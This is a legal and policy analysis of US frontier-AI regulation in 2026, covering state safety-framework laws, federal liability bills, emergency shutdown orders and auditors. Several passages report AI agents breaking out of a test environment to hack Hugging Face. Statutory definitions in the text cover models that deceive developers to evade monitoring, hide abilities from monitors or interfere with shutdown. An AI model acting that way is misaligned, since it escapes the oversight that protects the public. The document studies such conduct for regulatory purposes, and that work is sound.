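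On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already has a provision on reckless damage that might reach a company that disables its safeguards and leaves a model connected to outside networks. But that provision still requires somebody to have intentionally accessed the victim's computer. Under the new bill, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but did not install reasonable safeguards. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability before the Hugging Face intrusion, so a developer in that position could hardly deny such knowledge.

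The bill would also cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Murphy says executives could go to prison, a threat that still works when the company cannot pay damages.

Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment that she had not yet formally introduced. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their AI agents. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the bill's subject more narrowly as hacking. Only the broader version would help a person whose savings an agent has spent by mistake.

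Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use, provided the developers publish key facts about the model's design, as PYMNTS reports. This would give professionals better information but leave them and their clients to bear losses that only the developer could have prevented.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, Crowell & Moring notes, but President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, can veto bills it passes.

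## State laws that enforce developers' own safety plans

While the liability bills are pending in Congress, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is their written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own plan. California chose this design after its governor vetoed a bill that would have set a standard of care for all large developers.

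### A duty of reasonable care, and a veto

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

Before training a model, developers needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later law. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would have done little about a model that others had already downloaded. Developers also had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and they could not release one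 that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also required outside audits and created a state board to issue guidance and update the thresholds.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a $1 billion training run, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million.

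Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any regulation should be based on evidence about how AI capabilities are developing.

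His complaint about high-risk settings points towards regulating AI by its intended purpose, as the original part of the EU's AI Act does, and has the same weakness. Someone who asks a general assistant for help with a pathogen is not using it in a setting that any provider declared high-risk. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but a duty of reasonable care can adjust as evidence arrives, because courts ask what a careful developer would have done given what was known at the time.

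### From a standard of care to a published promise

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency and cited how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and legislators amended it to include some of the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

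SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for such a model, protection against theft, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to the committee's analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it hires them when it thinks they would be useful.

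Newsom's veto had criticised the scope of SB 1047, yet SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and narrowed the main duties further with a revenue test. SB 53 dropped the substantive requirements to take reasonable care and maintain a shutdown capability, along with the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. One defence of keeping the threshold is that errors of scope do less damage when the duties are light. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, although only the legislature can adopt them.

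In Kaplow's terms, SB 1047 was a standard, and courts would have decided what it required after the developer had acted. Under SB 53 the developer writes a rule for itself in advance, and a court decides only whether the developer followed it. If a framework promises four weeks of outside testing for hacking ability before every release, and the company stops after two, the state has to prove that the company made the promise and broke it. It doesn't have to persuade a judge that a careful developer would have tested for four weeks, which would require expert witnesses and might take years.

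### The three laws side by side

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

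Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and it passed the state's House unanimously, the Daily Herald reports. Support from the companies a law regulates may mean that the law is sensible, or that it places little burden on them.

The California entries below follow the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), and the New York entries follow the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois coverage tests, 24-hour rule and whistleblower clause come from the version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

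| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Severe harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
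| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who handle serious safety risks | None in the Act | Yes, for the same group |
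| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties |

Under all three laws, the harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The damage must come from a single incident, so 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each would not count, even though they add up to $2 billion.

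New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contact details and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is formally a restriction, but in practice it is closer to a registration requirement, because the statement contains nothing about the model's safety and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The more important difference may be the regulator, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

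Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's yearly audit. Under the Senate's version, the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. An honest auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that had promised almost nothing in its framework. A Californian proposal, SB 813, would instead have private verifiers judge whether a developer's controls are adequate.

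All three laws also face federal opposition. A White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### What counts as an incident

The duty to report is narrower than the deadlines suggest. A *critical safety incident* in the California law is one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
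- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's law and the Illinois Senate's version use the same list. Every item except the deception clause requires harm that has already happened. If thieves copied a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Legislators narrowed several categories from earlier drafts of SB 53 so that they cover only events that result in harm.

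The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how uncertain the deception clause is. Nobody died, so a duty to report could arise only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The clause exempts behaviour in a test "designed to elicit" such deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the exemption may not apply. The company could still argue that the agents had misused a badly isolated network without deceiving anyone, or that the intrusion did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

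A reporting duty that applies mostly after people have been hurt will produce few records of minor faults, which are the records nuclear analysts rely on. Requiring confidential reports when model parameters are stolen or agents leave their test environments would add little work for developers, since they have to investigate such events anyway.

The civil penalty in each law applies only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report critical incidents, but it does not face that penalty for hiding one.

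### Protection for employees who speak up

Usually only people inside a company can see that it has broken a promise about testing, so the chance of punishment depends heavily on whether employees report it. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or that it has broken the law. California already protected workers who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also protects those who report dangers that break no law, which matters because few risky decisions in AI development are illegal.

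If an employer dismisses a safety tester who reported a danger, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, give the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation, and show the reports to directors every quarter.

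California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who works on training and sees an alarming result may not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. New York dropped its special protection for whistleblowers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies. Extending California's protection to everyone who works on a frontier model would be an inexpensive improvement, because it would raise the chance of detecting problems without paying for inspectors.

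### Why a developer gains by promising less

Suppose two developers release equally capable models with the same untested safeguards. The first company promised in its framework to release such a model only after outside experts had spent 200 hours trying and failing to break the safeguards. The second promised only to apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. Only the first company has broken the law. Its lawyers will probably recommend the second company's wording for next year's framework, and the law allows the change.

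California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The deadline runs from the change, so a developer could apparently weaken a promise and release a model before publishing the new version or explaining the change. Requiring developers to publish 30 days before a weaker promise takes effect would close this gap.

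Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, supporting every score with quotations and reasons. They found that companies often left themselves room with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even about decisions as serious as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and another team might have scored some items differently. But a prosecutor would face the same vague wording, and Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

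They also found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The best-known example came later, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

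This happened less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but competition is a more likely cause than fear of a fine. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation lets a company promise less by putting a cautious minimum in the enforceable document and its ambitions in the other. SB 53 limits this a little by forbidding developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere. However, it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it does not stop a developer from openly withdrawing a pledge.

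### What a $1 million fine deters

Suppose the company that promised four weeks of outside testing and stopped after two has annual revenue of $40 billion. It releases its model two weeks early and takes in about $1.5 billion in revenue during that time. If the early release adds 5 per cent of that to its profit, the company gains about $77 million. With a one in five chance of punishment, the condition *p* × *f* > *g* requires a fine above $385 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 13 minutes. Fines for a first violation in all three states would total at most $3 million.

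The laws do not say how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release, but the state would need to prove about 385. Even the penalty under SB 1047 would have been too small in this case. If training had cost $1 billion and the two missing weeks had created an imminent threat to the public, the bill's first-offence maximum of $100 million would have deterred only gains below $20 million.

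The small fine should still work for routine duties. If a transparency report costs $50,000 to prepare, an expected fine of $200,000 gives the company a good reason to publish it. But the company may gain much more than that by hiding an embarrassing incident, because disclosure could drive customers away.

A developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework may also lose more in a lawsuit than it pays in fines. The three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a victim who sues for negligence could show the jury that the developer had itself considered four weeks of testing necessary. Private lawsuits therefore reinforce the state's fines, but the risk of being sued also gives the developer's lawyers one more reason to keep the framework vague.

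Raising the fine alone would strengthen developers' incentives both to follow their frameworks and to weaken them. A developer that risked a $400 million fine for stopping a test early would be more likely to finish the test, but also more likely to drop the four-week testing commitment from its next framework. Neither effect is strong when the fine is $1 million. Legislators who want larger fines therefore need to set minimum requirements for frameworks at the same time.

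### Comparison and minimum content

Supporters of publication can reply that companies have reasons to promise more, because business customers, insurers and potential employees can read the frameworks and prefer a developer with better ones. Stelling and colleagues could grade the 12 companies only because the frameworks were public, and repeating the grading every year would show which companies' grades had fallen. SB 53 makes such comparisons easier by requiring developers to justify each material change. Publication also gives legislators examples of commitments that a company has found workable.

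The reply is persuasive when customers bear the risk themselves. A bank will care whether a model leaks its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help somebody make a pathogen, because nearly all of that harm would fall on strangers. Reputation therefore helps least with the catastrophic risks these laws address.

Requiring minimum content is a better answer. For each topic, a legislature could start from the strongest commitment that any company has already made. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest this would work best for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework that combined the best current practices would score 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20. A law could require companies to have a named executive who can stop a release, as companies in other risky industries already do. For analysing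 and evaluating risk, the combined score is only 39 per cent, so detailed requirements there might lock immature methods into law.

If companies knew that any strong commitment might become compulsory for everyone, some would avoid making one. A leading developer might still welcome such a rule, since it would bind rivals too. The EU already has a partial version, because Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks regardless of what they have written in their frameworks.

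### The first disputes

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as high risk for hacking. According to the group, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer, and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied, *Fortune* reported. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

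A developer should not benefit from writing an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. Developers would then have a reason to write precisely, though some would respond by writing less.

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI includes a claim about misleading safety statements. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but caps the fine at $1 million for each one, so older consumer-protection law may be the stronger basis for such a claim.

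Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of them, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblowers. New York's first summary is due a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, the states may have to leave out many details to keep the companies anonymous.

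## The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders to stop a model

None of the three state laws lets officials switch off a model because it is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce that power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The duties, deadlines and penalties below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

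### Three tiers of developer

Any company that has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is a *frontier developer*. It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A *large* developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of its compliance, and register with the Commerce Department. A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

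A company that has spent $2 billion on its models but earned $100 million would count as large under the bill, but California's revenue test would exempt it from most duties.

The bill would also fix two weaknesses in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer would gain less by promising little. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control, even if nobody was harmed.

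The Under Secretary must review the coverage thresholds every two years and consider advances in efficiency, but can only raise them, not lower them. If a new method produced a model as dangerous as those already covered with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. The thresholds are the same (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident), and so are the three routes to that harm: help with a weapon, an attack or serious crime without human oversight, and escape from control. The risk must be foreseeable and material. For the first route, the bill adds cyber weapons and counts any help that is not publicly available, while the state laws count only expert-level help.

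The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available in a similar form outside AI models. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The bill sets no numerical threshold for a "material" risk. A one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, and a 5 per cent chance of 60 deaths to three. An official who looked only at probability might call the second risk material and dismiss the first.

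### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. American agencies routinely put a dollar value on lives, so the $500 billion can include deaths. The benefits outweigh the risk if the annual chance of catastrophe is below 20 ÷ 500, or 4 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent annual chance would pass this test, although its chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years would be 26 per cent. The NRC's target for damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 a year, regardless of how useful the electricity is.

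The benchmark can also excuse a developer from cheap precautions. If a $100 million safeguard cut the annual chance from 3 to 1 per cent, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, and Shavell's test would clearly require it. But a verifier could not demand it under the benchmark, because the model already passes without it.

The bill doesn't explain how to count benefits either, and the developer would probably prefer a method that gives a larger figure. If customers could switch to a rival model that is nearly as good, the developer's model might add only $1 billion of value a year, and the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe would fall from 4 to 0.2 per cent.

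Even if everyone agreed on the benefits, they would disagree about the risk. If informed estimates of the annual chance ranged from 0.01 to 10 per cent, the expected harm would range from $50 million to $50 billion. A $20 billion benefit falls within that range, so a verifier could not tell whether this model passes.

Verifiers would probably check something easier, such as how well the safeguards resist attack. The Under Secretary must approve each verifier's methods before licensing it, so those methods would become the working standard. A better benchmark would require any safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs, and set a maximum acceptable risk. Verifiers would still need to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk, but they could often do that without agreeing on the total risk.

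### How an emergency order works

Instead of applying the benefit test, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an *imminent catastrophic risk* before stopping it. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the definition could include a risk that exists today of a disaster that might happen in five years, but the word "imminent" suggests something narrower. The courts would settle the question, because federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024.

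The Secretary starts with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to be heard and fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly after the order. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.

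To keep the model stopped for longer, the Secretary needs a *final order*, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The Secretary can limit the order to certain users, uses or ways of reaching the model, and so could disable hacking tools without taking a chatbot away from schools. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making small changes and releasing the model under a new name.

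### One model from referral to release

Suppose the bill has become law and a company sells Heron, a fictional agent that can find and exploit unknown flaws in power stations' control systems. Its verifier discovers that ordinary users can get around the safeguards.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The verifier concludes that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 72 hours to tell the Secretary |
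| 6 March | The Secretary issues a provisional order without notice, suspending all outside access |
| 10 March | The company asks for a hearing, six days before the deadline |
| 9 April | The Secretary upholds the order on the last permitted day |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would lapse |
| 17 April | The company sues in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable by 27 April |
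| 20 May | The company meets the order's conditions for release and applies to have it lifted |
| 3 June | The Secretary lifts the order on the last permitted day |

If the company had not fixed Heron, the final order would have lapsed on 13 July unless the Secretary renewed it. One renewal could have kept Heron offline until 11 October.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the evidence and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill doesn't define. The Secretary may choose an officer to hold the hearing but still makes the decision, so the same official both accuses and judges the company.

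No court can review the evidence until the final order, 39 days after Heron went offline. Before then, the company can only claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If Heron earns $20 billion a year, those 39 days cost the company about $2.1 billion in sales. Filing a lawsuit against the final order does not suspend it, but a court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Judges applying that test ask whether the official considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, and don't decide for themselves whether Heron is dangerous.

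A company that ignores an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. If Heron makes a 20 per cent profit, it earns about $11 million a day, slightly more than the maximum daily penalty for a single violation. Other sanctions are stronger. A court must order compliance once the government proves a violation, and a person who wilfully breaks an emergency order can go to prison for up to ten years.

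### Rival proposals for stopping a model

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What they must establish | When a court can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order |
| Senate draft | The federal government | That the model is unsafe | When the company challenges the decision |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Before the model stops |
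| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a listed incident has already happened | After the order |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks on the Senate draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, but in September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who test the models. If those tests became a condition of every release, the draft would be close to a licensing law.

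Anthropic has privately shared its own bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger that justifies an order must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Heron would stay online until the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to suspend it, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. That would protect developers, including Anthropic, from an official with a grudge. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but they might hesitate to stop a widely used product on technical evidence that the company had not yet answered.

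Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Its listed incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. They also include interference with a shutdown instruction, or a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, even if nobody is harmed, so the Secretary could act after a warning sign and before a disaster.

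Another listed incident is a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Officials who rely on it would have to prove what the model's goal was, which raises the same difficulties as a rule about goals. They could avoid this by relying instead on recorded conduct, such as a failed shutdown.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may cover the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI was testing its agents at the time. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had plainly lost control of its environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the exclusion applied. A better clause would end the exclusion as soon as a model reached an outside system without permission.

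The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to throttle or shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so a company that has never practised a shutdown might receive an emergency order. The maximum penalty for disobeying a kill-switch order is $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause addresses a real concern, because the government had already temporarily restricted the release of Anthropic models over their hacking ability, according to Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation*. Homeland Security might argue that its order rested on a past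 incident rather than an imminent risk, but a company would certainly challenge that.

### What the government can do now

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it largely consists of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has called for "self-policing". If an auditor found Heron dangerous, the accord would not oblige the company to withdraw it.

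Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their public release, according to Eastern Eye's *US lawmakers want the power to pull the plug*. Such an assessment could provide the evidence for an emergency order. But an executive order cannot give the president any power over companies that does not already come from Congress or the Constitution, and a later president can revoke it.

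### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" makes it less certain that the bill would block all three, since California's duties were already in force when Trahan and Obernolte introduced it. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

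The ban on state reporting rules covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", but the federal duty that would replace those rules covers only models above 10^26 operations. A state might therefore be unable to require a report from the developer of a smaller model, even though no federal law required one.

The technology industry wants one set of rules. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and it is weak support for this bill because the bill would displace only a small part of state AI law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December panel that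 inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument matters for AI law in general but less for this bill, because few small companies train frontier models.

Opponents fear that Congress would stop the states from acting and then fail to keep its own law current. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have frozen some state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The override in the July bill is narrower but has no end date.

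On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn the override into a *floor*, replacing state laws that protect people less than the federal one but keeping those that protect them more. The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports. A state law with a 48-hour deadline that covered fewer companies would be harder to classify, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Congress could reduce such disputes by comparing laws one duty at a time.

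The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

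Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 4 December, AP reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain. Neither House bill had become law, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

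### Emergency powers or routine licences

The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, and OpenAI took another week to conclude that its agents were probably responsible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that recognised the danger on the first day could have spent the whole attack preparing its referral and still met the 72-hour deadline. An emergency order is therefore too slow to stop an attack already under way, though it could prevent a later one.

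There would be more warning of many dangers, because testers may find a dangerous ability weeks before release. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could act then. But a developer below the top tier has no verifier and may publish its report on the day of release. Officials might not learn what the model can do until then. Requiring developers to file a confidential version of the report 30 days before release would close this gap without making every company wait for approval.

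Licensing would catch more problems before release, but it would delay safe models too. Suppose developers release 20 major models a year, each worth $1 billion a year more than the one it replaces, and a licence takes 60 days. The delays would cost about $3.3 billion a year. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, licensing would have to cut its annual chance by about 0.66 percentage points more than emergency powers do to justify the delays. People who think catastrophe is fairly likely could accept that it would, but a reduction that large is impossible if the total risk is only 0.1 per cent.

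If officials do nothing, a licensing system keeps a model off the market, but a system of emergency orders leaves it on. The NRC's delay at Davis-Besse shows that a regulator may hesitate to stop a profitable operation, and the Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business. According to AP, Trump has also bristled at anything that could slow the industry. The bill requires a verifier to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, who only has to consider the referral. Requiring the Secretary to issue a written decision within five days would make inaction harder to hide.

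An emergency order cannot undo the publication of a model's parameters. The order binds the company, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded a copy. The case for requiring prior permission is therefore much stronger for publication. Congress could require permission only before a developer publishes a frontier model's parameters, and rely on emergency orders for models that stay on the developer's own computers.

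## Independent inspectors and who pays them

The Secretary of Commerce could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers only after learning that a model was dangerous. For the largest developers, the bill relies on private inspectors to discover such dangers. California passed two laws on AI inspectors in September 2026. Under the bill and both laws, a company would normally choose and pay its own inspector. This arrangement has corrupted inspections in other industries, and a large experiment in India tested a way to fix it.

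### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that two employees will approve every download of a model's parameters. An auditor can check whether the company kept this promise by comparing the download log with the approvals. If every download had two approvals, the company passes. Another inspector might ask whether two approvals would stop a foreign intelligence service that had stolen two employees' passwords. The company could fail that inspection even if it kept its promise.

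The first inspection is a *compliance audit*, which Illinois will require from 2028, and the second is an *adequacy assessment*. Two competent inspectors should usually agree about compliance, but they may honestly disagree about adequacy because it depends on technical judgement and on how much risk is acceptable. This makes it harder to prove that an adequacy assessment was careless or too favourable to the client.

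### Regulatory markets

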